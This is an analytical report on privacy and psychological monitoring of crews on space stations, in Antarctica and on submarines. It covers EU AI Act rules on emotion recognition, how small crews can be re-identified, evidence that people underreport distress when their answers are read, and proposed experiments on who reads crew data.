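Research on a station crew member needs approval from an international review board and the person's written, informed consent. Under the Code, volunteers can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and may not face discipline or other disadvantages for doing so. The review board, the crew's flight surgeon, the flight director and the commander can also stop research that endangers a crew member or the mission.

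Astronauts have less freedom to refuse monitoring that their employer requires. They can refuse the annual medical examination, but then they cannot complete the recertification needed to fly.

The Code is less clear about whether research results can affect flight assignments. It protects the decision to withdraw, and the privacy rules should make research data hard for managers to obtain. But it does not explicitly prohibit managers from considering such data when they choose a crew. An agency that wants people to volunteer their psychological data could promise in the consent form that managers will not use it in this way.

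The same wristband can collect data for both research and monitoring, as NASA planned for the ARCHeR study on Artemis II. If a crew member left a study like that, mission control would lose data it uses to monitor their safety and would know that they had left. The consent form should therefore state whether withdrawing also stops the data from reaching mission control.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

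The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, voice, gait, typing rhythm and heartbeat. They define a workplace broadly, including temporary and mobile sites, and cover contractors, trainees and volunteers. The ban has no exception for workers who consent.

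Applied to the tools that researchers have tested or proposed for crews, the guidelines give some surprising results.

| Possible tool | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A wristband that estimates fatigue | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state and not an emotion |
| A program that infers anxiety from pitch and pauses | Banned unless the medical or safety exception applies |
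| A program that infers stress from typing rhythm | Banned unless an exception applies |
| A program that infers low mood from the words of a message | Outside the ban, because written text is not biometric data |
| A system that infers a team's emotional tone from video calls to prevent conflict | Banned unless an exception applies |
| A proximity sensor that only measures time together | Probably outside the ban, because it does not infer an emotion |

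The ban does not depend on how intrusive a system is. A program could search Ana's written diary for signs of despair without breaching the ban, while one that measured only the pitch of her voice could be illegal. Data protection law would still apply to the diary.

#### The medical and safety exception

The Commission interprets the exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General stress monitoring does not qualify, nor does detecting burnout or depression at work. A continuous depression detector for a crew would therefore probably be illegal, even if its designers only wanted to help.

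Safety reasons must concern life and health. The guidelines allow an employer to measure anxiety if high stress would create a specific danger, for instance when someone operates dangerous machines. A spacewalk fits that example. The Commission also wants strict limits on how long such monitoring lasts and whom it covers, though an agency might argue that every hour in a spacecraft is dangerous. The employer may not reuse the data for other purposes, such as assessing job performance.

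The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the law does not distinguish between an emotion and a mood, so it is unclear whether the ban covers detecting months of low spirits. It also suggests that the ban could cover attempts to detect suicidal intentions at work. The safety exception would be the obvious defence of such a system, since its purpose is to save a life.

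The definition of biometric data is also uncertain. Under the EU's data protection law, the term covers only data that can identify a person. The Commission does not apply that condition to the ban, but if a court did, the ban would not cover many systems that detect emotions.

#### Present status

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Its enforcement rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). When the Commission sent that report in May, countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the ban. Most of the governments it consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices.

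The guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Emotion recognition systems that the ban does not cover count as high-risk and are subject to additional requirements. An amending law, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, has postponed those requirements until 2 December 2027, so a system that qualified for the medical exception could operate for another year before having to meet them.

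#### Which crews the law covers

A European passport does not decide whether the law protects an astronaut. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the law applies to organisations based in the EU that use AI systems, and to organisations elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. This leads to different results for different crews:

- **Concordia:** The French and Italian institutes that run the station are based in the EU, so the law would probably cover routine emotion monitoring there, even though the station is in Antarctica.
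- **A European astronaut on a NASA system:** The law might not apply if only NASA staff in Houston saw the results. It could apply if doctors at the European Space Agency's astronaut centre in Cologne used them.
- **A French submarine:** The law excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.
- **A research study:** The law excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research. The separate exemption for testing products before sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tried out a product on a working crew might have to comply.

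The European Space Agency (ESA) is a harder case because it is an intergovernmental organisation separate from the EU, and some of its members, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, are not EU countries. The wording still appears to cover ESA, because the agency has its headquarters in Paris and Article 2 exempts international organisations only when they cooperate on law enforcement and judicial matters. Enforcement is less certain, because ESA's founding convention gives it legal immunities and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

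### Why removing names is not enough

Researchers usually replace names with codes before they publish. In a crew of six, a reader can often reverse this with a few ordinary facts. Suppose that Ana is "P4" in two papers about her mission:

1. A paper on sleep reports that P4 slept the least and had the highest depression score.
2. A paper on medical training mentions that P4 treated a crewmate's burn on day 140.
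3. The agency's website lists Ana as the crew's only doctor.

Any reader who combines these sources can work out that Ana had the highest depression score, even though no single source reveals anything about her mental health. Her crewmates need less information to work this out because they remember who treated the burn.

Nationality can be just as revealing. Mars-500 had one Chinese crew member, whose name is public, so a result for "the Chinese participant" identifies him. A reader who sees a result for one of the two Europeans has a 50% chance of guessing which one it was.

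In their Mars-500 papers, Basner's and Johannes's groups used the same letters for the six men. This is scientifically useful because readers can compare one man's depression scores with the time he spent near his crewmates. But anyone who works out which man a letter stands for in one paper can then identify him in the other.

NASA reviews every abstract, presentation and paper that uses astronaut data from its archives to check whether readers could trace the data to a person. To catch a case like Ana's, the reviewers would have to compare each paper with everything else that is public about the mission. Researchers could also use a new code for each crew member in each paper and leave out roles and dates. That would protect the crew better, but other scientists could not check whether the person who slept badly was also the one who withdrew.

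#### An unnamed astronaut in a crew of four

A medical evacuation showed how little anonymity a small crew has. In January 2026, NASA brought the four members of Crew-11 home from the space station about a month early because one of them had a medical problem. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the agency withheld the person's name and condition. CBS 58's *Astronaut whose medical issue prompted NASA’s first early return from the ISS* describes this as NASA's long-established policy.

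The names of the four candidates were public. NASA had also disclosed that the astronaut fell ill on the eve of a planned spacewalk, according to SpaceQ's *The right call*. That detail could have drawn suspicion to anyone scheduled for the spacewalk, whether or not they were ill.

Seven weeks after that disclosure, on 25 February, Mike Fincke revealed that he was the astronaut. *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation* (2026) reports that NASA released the information at his request. Neither he nor the agency disclosed his exact condition, according to Scientific American. Fincke could therefore choose when to come forward and what to keep private. Until he came forward, people could also speculate about the health of his three crewmates. The speculation could have been harder on all four if the agency had described the problem as psychological.

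### Four ways to share the data

Before a mission starts, an agency can choose who will see a crew member's data. The main options differ in how much they help in a crisis and how much of that data they expose on an ordinary day.

| Design | Safety gain | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person sees the data | The person can act early, but nobody else can step in | Lowest |
| Mission control sees crew-level summaries | The ground can spot shared problems, such as a bad schedule, but may miss one person in trouble | Moderate, because others can sometimes work out individual scores |
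| The system releases data above a threshold | Someone can respond to a serious or lasting change | High for anyone who triggers an alarm, including a false one |
| Mission control sees everything | Specialists can notice early or unusual changes | Highest, because every bad night is visible to the employer |

#### Data for the person only

Smith and colleagues are exploring a simple, private tool that people in extreme environments could use to manage their own well-being. Bioethics Today proposes running AI support for deep-space crews on an onboard server, mainly to make it faster and more reliable. Such a server would also make it easier to avoid sending personal data to the ground.

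This design may be the easiest to defend under EU law. The Commission's guidelines allow call centres to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results are not shared with human resources staff and cannot affect promotion. Managing one's own mood is not quite the same as training, so this exception may not apply.

The weakness is obvious when someone is too ill to respond, for example because of delirium or severe depression.

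#### Crew-level summaries

Averages hide individuals much less effectively in a crew of six than on a warship with hundreds of sailors. Suppose the crew's average stress score is 30 out of 100 on Monday. On Tuesday, Ana does not answer the questionnaire, and the average of the other five is 22. If their scores have not changed, anyone can calculate hers:

Ana's score = (6 × 30) − (5 × 22) = 180 − 110 = 70

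The agency could average the whole crew's scores over several weeks and publish nothing when someone's data are missing. Mission control would still learn whether a timetable was exhausting the whole crew, and it can fix the timetable without knowing who is most tired. But one person's crisis might barely change the average.

#### Release above a threshold

How much a threshold intrudes on privacy depends on how often the detector is wrong. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, most alarms after a single flagged day were false, and each false alarm would expose the data of someone who was not in serious distress. Waiting for several flagged days in a row would expose fewer people's data but delay help.

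A crew should agree to the threshold before launch, while its members can still refuse. The system could also show the warning to the person first and give them a day to explain it. That would be reasonable for a gradual loss of sleep but not for a sudden emergency.

#### Full access for mission control

A psychologist with full access to the crew's data could compare weeks of sleep, workload and messages, and might recognise a pattern that no fixed threshold would catch. However, most crew data are too ambiguous for this to work reliably, and the employer would have a record of every bad night when it chose the next crew. Keeping managers out of the system would reduce that risk, but the flight surgeon would still be responsible for both treating the crew and advising the employer on their fitness to fly.

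The signal delay on a Mars mission also reduces the benefit of letting mission control see the data. Mission control could adjust the next week's schedule, but it could not respond in time to stop a confused astronaut from opening the wrong valve.

#### When lives are at risk

No published trial appears to have compared these designs, so the choice between them has to be made by reasoning. While detectors remain inaccurate, it is probably best to start by giving the data only to the crew member being monitored, except in emergencies. Fatigue data could be shared more widely if the crew agrees, because wristbands measure sleep fairly well and poor sleep is less sensitive information than despair.

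The case for overriding privacy is strong on a spacecraft because one person's mistake can kill everyone and nobody can leave. If Ana says she plans to harm herself, or becomes confused just before operating an airlock, her privacy should not outweigh the crew's lives. The station's Code already allows disclosure for immediate safety.

An emergency does not justify revealing all of a crew member's data. If a crew member must not operate the airlock, the commander needs to know that, but does not need to see the person's diary or past mood scores. On a distant mission, the warning has to go to someone on board, and the crew needs a second recipient in case the commander is the person in danger.

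A weak statistical warning, such as one based only on poor sleep and curt messages, is not a good reason to override privacy. The crew can often reduce the danger without disclosing anyone's data, for instance by having two people check every airlock operation, whoever is on duty.

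## Whether monitored crews underreport distress

Rules about who can see crew members' data can also affect what they report. For example, a crew member may rate her mood differently if she expects a flight surgeon to read her scores.

Psychologists who say that crews underreport distress can mean three things. People may hide symptoms because they could lose their job for answering honestly. They may describe themselves favourably even when honesty carries no risk. Or the monitoring itself may change how they behave or add to their stress. These problems need different remedies. For example, keeping managers away from the data would help people who fear for their careers, but not people who are ashamed of feeling low.

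### Fear of losing the job

Some of the best evidence comes from soldiers, because researchers have asked them similar questions with and without their names attached. US soldiers who return from a war zone must complete a health assessment that includes questions about mental health. In 2008, Army researchers including Christopher Warner gave soldiers from one infantry brigade an anonymous survey at the same time as this assessment. Of the 3,502 soldiers who took the assessment, the researchers invited 2,500 to take the survey, and 1,712 did.

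Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), suicidal thoughts and interest in getting help two to four times as often on an anonymous survey as on an assessment that identified them by name. If the anonymous answers were accurate, the named assessment missed between half and three-quarters of the soldiers who had these problems or wanted help.

About a third of the invited soldiers did not take part, and those with symptoms may have been more willing to answer. But even if none of the nonparticipants had symptoms, the rates reported anonymously would still be about 1.4 to 2.7 times those reported under soldiers' names. Differences in who answered are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

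Of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine assessment. That is far fewer than the gap implies, so some soldiers may have kept quiet for other reasons, or may have been unwilling to admit their discomfort even anonymously. In Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*, Warner said soldiers worried about the effect on their careers and what others would think of them. The study cannot separate these two motives.

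Researchers can also check self-reports against medical records. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) compared the two for 15,195 US service members who had completed a questionnaire under their own names before deployment. As the title indicates, the questionnaire did poorly at identifying who had recently received a diagnosis.

#### Pilots who avoid doctors

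Pilots resemble astronauts in that a medical examiner can stop them from flying. The neurologist William Hoffman and six other physicians surveyed US pilots about whether this risk made them avoid health care. The Air Line Pilots Association's article *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023) reports that 2,111 pilots (56.1%) had avoided care at some point, mainly because they feared losing their medical certificate, and that 994 (26.8%) had misrepresented or withheld information.

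These percentages may not apply to pilots in general. The survey was open to anyone certified to fly in the United States, and the results cover 3,765 people who chose to answer online, according to *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*. Pilots with a grievance about medical rules may have been more likely to respond. Hoffman's team recruited respondents through social media advertisements and Air Force clinics, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*. Despite that article's title, the sample was not limited to airline pilots.

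The survey also asked about pilots' whole history and about health problems of every kind, so a pilot who once failed to mention a sore knee counts as having withheld information. The results show that fear of losing a certificate is widespread, but they do not measure how much psychological distress a particular medical examination misses.

The figures were higher among military pilots. In *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, 72% of about 264 pilots reported avoiding care and 42.5% had withheld information at a medical screening. A third had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a doctor's attention.

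*Mental health of airline pilots in France* describes an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots. Of these, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. If a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer, 54.0% would be willing to report symptoms.

That result suggests that changing the rules would lead pilots to disclose some problems they now hide, but the question was hypothetical, and pilots might not trust a real guarantee. Also, 46% did not say they would report symptoms even if their careers were protected. Some of them may have had no symptoms to report, and others may have had reasons for silence unrelated to their licence. *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, a 2026 review, summarises research on US Air Force pilots in which professional identity and worries about confidentiality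 also affected what they disclosed.

### Looking well when nothing is at stake

To test whether people would hide distress even without a threat to their job, researchers have to remove that threat. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) came close to doing so with 611 British military personnel in Iraq.

The researchers alternated two versions of a questionnaire, so that every second person received an anonymous one. The other version asked for name, date of birth, service number and address. Both groups were promised that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for treatment, so an honest answer had no official consequences.

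| Answer | Named questionnaire (296 people) | Anonymous questionnaire (315 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% |
| Probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Getting help "would be too embarrassing" | 32.5% | 41.6% |
| "I would be seen as weak" | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| "It would affect my career" | 41.1% | 41.8% |

People were about as willing to say under their own names as anonymously that getting help would affect their career. But they were less willing to admit under their own names that they feared embarrassment or looking weak. This suggests that they were protecting their image as well as their jobs.

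The evidence on symptoms is less clear. The difference in common mental disorders was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a report on the anonymous version to twice the odds. The difference in PTSD was significant, but it is based on five cases in one group and 15 in the other. Fear and colleagues also did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

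The study also cannot completely rule out fear of consequences. About a quarter of each group doubted that a visit to a mental health professional would stay confidential, and some of them may have distrusted the researchers' promise too.

Anonymity seems to have made less difference to reports of common disorders such as depression in the British study than in the American one. That would make sense if the official consequences of the American assessment discouraged honesty. But the armies also used different questionnaires, and the Americans answered after their deployment, whereas the British answered while still in Iraq.

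Some people may also fail to report distress because they do not recognise it. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a narrative review, cites evidence that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health but less confident about their colleagues'. Depression is about as common among pilots as in the general population, yet disclosure is disproportionately low. A crewmate or a record of poor sleep might help someone who believes nothing is wrong, but a promise of confidentiality does not.

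Researchers cannot easily predict which crew members will present themselves too favourably. In Mars-500, social desirability scores recorded before the mission did not show who would stay silent about stress.

### What astronauts and their agencies say

The evidence from astronauts is more direct but mostly anecdotal. Goemaere (2018), in *Human Space Exploration from a Self-Determination Theory Perspective*, recounts a lecture in which Frank De Winne, a Belgian former commander of the space station, told students that astronauts are generally not keen on psychologists because they believe psychologists can keep them from flying. According to De Winne, astronauts rarely use the private psychological conferences and prefer to confide in partners, relatives or friends.

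He knew the job firsthand, but he gave no figures, and this account is a former student's recollection of his lecture. He also served on the supervisory board for her dissertation. If he is right, the psychologist may learn little from the conferences, even though they take place every two weeks.

Extracts from a later report on Jack Stuster's astronaut journals show that astronauts can be reluctant to voice even ordinary complaints. Two crewmates talked one astronaut out of asking the ground why a camera had to record someone standing still. Another astronaut wrote that telling the ground a task had taken too long was "an admission of lack of ability". A third did not want to look like a slacker or a complainer. These writers worried about their reputations, which can affect future assignments, so their comments fit both motives for hiding problems.

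Crews have also kept quiet for reasons unrelated to their careers. *Do astronauts benefit from autonomy?* (Goemaere, Brenning and colleagues, 2018) describes how the cosmonaut Valentin Lebedev and his crewmate chose not to report a fire on their station, to avoid panic on the ground. A crew could also withhold a quarrel to avoid alarming mission control.

In its 2001 report *Safe Passage*, a National Academies committee warned that underreporting would make it harder to establish how astronauts normally adapt psychologically to a long flight. Without such norms, doctors cannot tell whether a particular astronaut's low mood is unusual. The committee also noted that concern for astronauts' privacy was one of the stated reasons researchers had analysed so little data.

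In *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, Giguère, Marois and colleagues (2026) refer to astronauts' "documented reluctance" to have their emotions monitored, but cite no source. They suggest adding measures that people control less easily, such as facial analysis, eye tracking and clothing that records heart activity. These might produce more complete data, but they would also make it harder for people who are reluctant to share their emotions to refuse.

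Giguère and colleagues also report that, in NASA's data, anxiety symptoms occurred in flight about once every 1.2 years and depression symptoms about once every 7.2 years. The data come from flight surgeons' notes on weekly medical conferences, so they include only what astronauts told their doctors or what the doctors noticed. The true rates could be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

Career worries might matter less on a Mars mission. Goemaere and her co-authors point out that station astronauts have a reason to impress mission control because they hope to fly again, whereas a Mars mission would probably be a crew's last flight. A Mars crew might therefore be more candid, as Shuttle payload specialists seem to have been, although its members would still care about their reputation and how their crewmates saw them.

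### Whether being watched adds stress

The research most often connected with this question comes from HI-SEAS, the dome in Hawaii. In their proximity study at Concordia, Basner and colleagues cite one HI-SEAS study as evidence that people who perceive more privacy are less stressed, happier and on better terms with mission control. They use this to argue for simple proximity sensors over badges that record features of the voice.

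*Life on mars from a self-determination theory perspective* (Goemaere, Van Caelenberg and colleagues, 2019) followed three women and three men through the year-long fourth HI-SEAS mission. Each week, the crew answered questions about three psychological needs: autonomy, competence, and relatedness to crewmates and to loved ones at home. Autonomy here means acting willingly and in line with one's own values, which is different from acting without help. The abstract mentions no measure of privacy.

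In weeks when crew members felt more autonomous and closer to their crewmates, they reported less stress, more happiness, better cooperation with mission control and less irritation with it. Basner's group links almost the same outcomes to privacy, so "privacy" may be a loose term for autonomy. The two are different, because someone can have a lot of freedom at work while wearing a sensor all day, or have a private room but no say over the schedule.

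The results are also only correlations. Stress may lower a crew member's feeling of autonomy by making mission control's messages seem more controlling. Autonomy and relatedness both declined during the mission, and stress could have changed over the same months for other reasons. All the answers also come from a single crew.

An earlier study by Goemaere's group found a similar pattern during the last eight weeks of the first HI-SEAS mission. Crew members cooperated better with mission control in weeks when they felt more autonomy, and they felt more autonomy when they perceived mission control's communication as supportive. The link between autonomy and cooperation is more convincing because it appeared in two crews, but neither study compared more monitoring with less.

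Goemaere and colleagues apply the theory to monitoring, arguing that wearable devices and analysis of recorded speech may feel restrictive unless the crew willingly accepts them. They worry about what space psychologists call "psychological closing", in which a crew communicates less with the ground, discusses fewer issues and becomes choosy about whom it talks to. Monitoring that makes a crew feel controlled could therefore reduce the information that reaches mission control.

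The recommendations for mission control are to give crews choices, explain the reason for a request, accept frustration without arguing, and say "you can" instead of "you must". For monitoring, this would mean letting crew members help choose the sensors and telling them what each one is for.

Research in ordinary workplaces offers only indirect support. Goemaere and her co-authors cite a study of motivation in general, which found that among 3,435 workers from nine cultures, people motivated by their own values put in more effort and were more satisfied than people driven by rewards or pressure. Astronauts also sleep where the sensors are, so they can't leave the monitoring behind at the end of the day as office workers can.

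It is therefore plausible that unwelcome monitoring adds to a crew's stress, but the HI-SEAS studies do not demonstrate it.

### Can sensors get around the problem?

Basner and colleagues make the best case for passive monitoring. Crews have little time for questionnaires, while a 14-gram wristband collects data all day without requiring them to answer questions. It is less intrusive than a video camera and cannot show whether two people were laughing or arguing. Most of the crew accepted it, and the 21 people in the analysis wore it for an average of about 86% of the daytime.

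Monitoring people with sensors saves them time, but it does not necessarily respect their privacy. People who fill in a questionnaire know what they have disclosed and can skip questions, whereas people who wear a sensor may not know what a program will later infer from its data. Basner's group says the technology can provide information "without compromising crew autonomy", while proposing that flight surgeons and psychologists use it for continuous monitoring. The claim about autonomy is untested, because the study did not report how participants felt about being monitored.

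Passive monitoring makes some kinds of concealment harder. A person can easily write "slept well" after a bad night, but would have to lie still for hours to make a wristband record good sleep. Other kinds of concealment remain possible, and they affect each signal differently.

| Signal | How a crew member could avoid it | What mission control would see |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband or badge | Take it off at difficult times | A gap that could also mean a flat battery |
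| Voice on official channels | Speak calmly and keep to facts | A cheerful, professional crew |
| Messages | Save complaints for private email | Fewer problems |
| Sensors or cameras in shared rooms | Argue somewhere else | A quiet room |

People at Concordia have already interrupted monitoring by taking off their chest sensors. De Winne describes astronauts who confide in relatives and avoid psychologists, which suggests that crews can also express distress through other channels. Crews might also take their arguments to unrecorded rooms, but this is a guess, because researchers would need a record of those rooms to find out.

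Underreporting can also mislead the developers of a distress detector. Suppose a crew has 100 person-days of distress but reports only 50 of them on questionnaires. A perfect detector would flag all 100, but developers who checked it against the questionnaires would count 50 of those alarms as false. A worse detector that flagged only the 50 reported days would get a perfect score. Developers who trusted the questionnaires would therefore choose the worse detector, which misses the distress that the crew doesn't report.

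Even with sensors, researchers still depend on candid answers, which people are more likely to give if they trust whoever reads them.

### An experiment on who reads the answers

No published study appears to have randomly assigned isolated crews to different levels of surveillance or different rules about who could see their psychological data. HERA's low-privacy campaign had no comparison group.

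Some researchers have varied how independent crews are from the ground. *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments* (Kanas, Saylor and colleagues, 2010) compared high and low autonomy in pilot studies at three simulation sites. *High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011) made the same comparison with six men in Moscow. These studies show that an agency can change its relationship with a crew as part of an experiment, and a similar experiment could test the effect of changing who reads the crew's answers.

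#### A design for HERA

HERA would suit this experiment because its crews repeat the same 45-day mission. After three days to settle in, each crew would spend 21 days under one rule and 21 days under the other:

- **Private:** Only the crew member sees their answers during the mission. Researchers receive a coded copy afterwards.
- **Shared:** The flight surgeon and a mission control psychologist read the answers every day, with names attached.

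Researchers would randomly assign half the crews to start under each rule. All four members of a crew would switch together, because people who share a habitat would soon discuss the rules with each other. The questions, wristbands, reaction tests and weekly private conferences would stay the same throughout. Researchers would tell each crew truthfully who could read the answers. Under both rules, any sign that someone might harm themselves or others would go straight to a doctor.

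The main outcome would be the average daily rating of stress and low mood. That rating alone could not separate hiding stress from having less of it, so the researchers would also need other measures:

- Sleep recorded by the wristband and lapses on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test
- Skipped questions and hours without a sensor
- Weekly ratings of autonomy, privacy and trust in mission control
- Problems that people describe in a confidential interview after the mission but did not report at the time

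Restricting sleep for one night in each period would help check whether people underreport tiredness. Everyone should be more tired the next day. If people reported less tiredness under the shared rule, but their reaction times slowed by the same amount in each period, they would probably be hiding it.

| Result under the shared rule | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Less reported stress, with the same sleep and reaction times | People hid some of their stress |
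| More reported stress and worse sleep | Having their answers read made people more stressed |
| The same reported stress but worse sleep | People became more stressed and hid it |
| No difference in any measure | The rule made little difference, or the crew did not believe it |

The number of crews limits how small an effect the experiment could detect. Suppose the difference between the two periods typically varies by five points from crew to crew on a 100-point stress scale. With four crews, the experiment could reliably detect an average effect only if it were at least about ten points. With eight crews the minimum would be about six points, and with 16 crews about four. A useful answer would therefore probably require at least two HERA campaigns.

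Trust may also recover slowly, so a crew that starts under the shared rule may remain cautious after switching to the private one. Researchers could check for this by comparing only the crews' first periods, although they would need more crews to do it well.

#### Testing the fear of losing a job

HERA volunteers are not usually risking a future flight, so their answers could show whether people protect their image or dislike being monitored, but not how much astronauts fear for their careers. Testing that fear would require studying people who could lose their posts.

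Submarine crews would be suitable for testing whether monitored crews underreport distress because they are isolated, have careers at stake and are large enough for researchers to assign individuals at random. Half the sailors on each boat would receive an anonymous questionnaire for outside researchers, and the other half a named one for the Navy's medical staff. If 20% reported symptoms anonymously and 10% under their names, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four crews of 120 would be enough if about five in six sailors took part.

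Nobody could follow up a worrying answer on an anonymous form. Every sailor should therefore also receive contact details for someone they could talk to in confidence, on board or as soon as the boat reached port.
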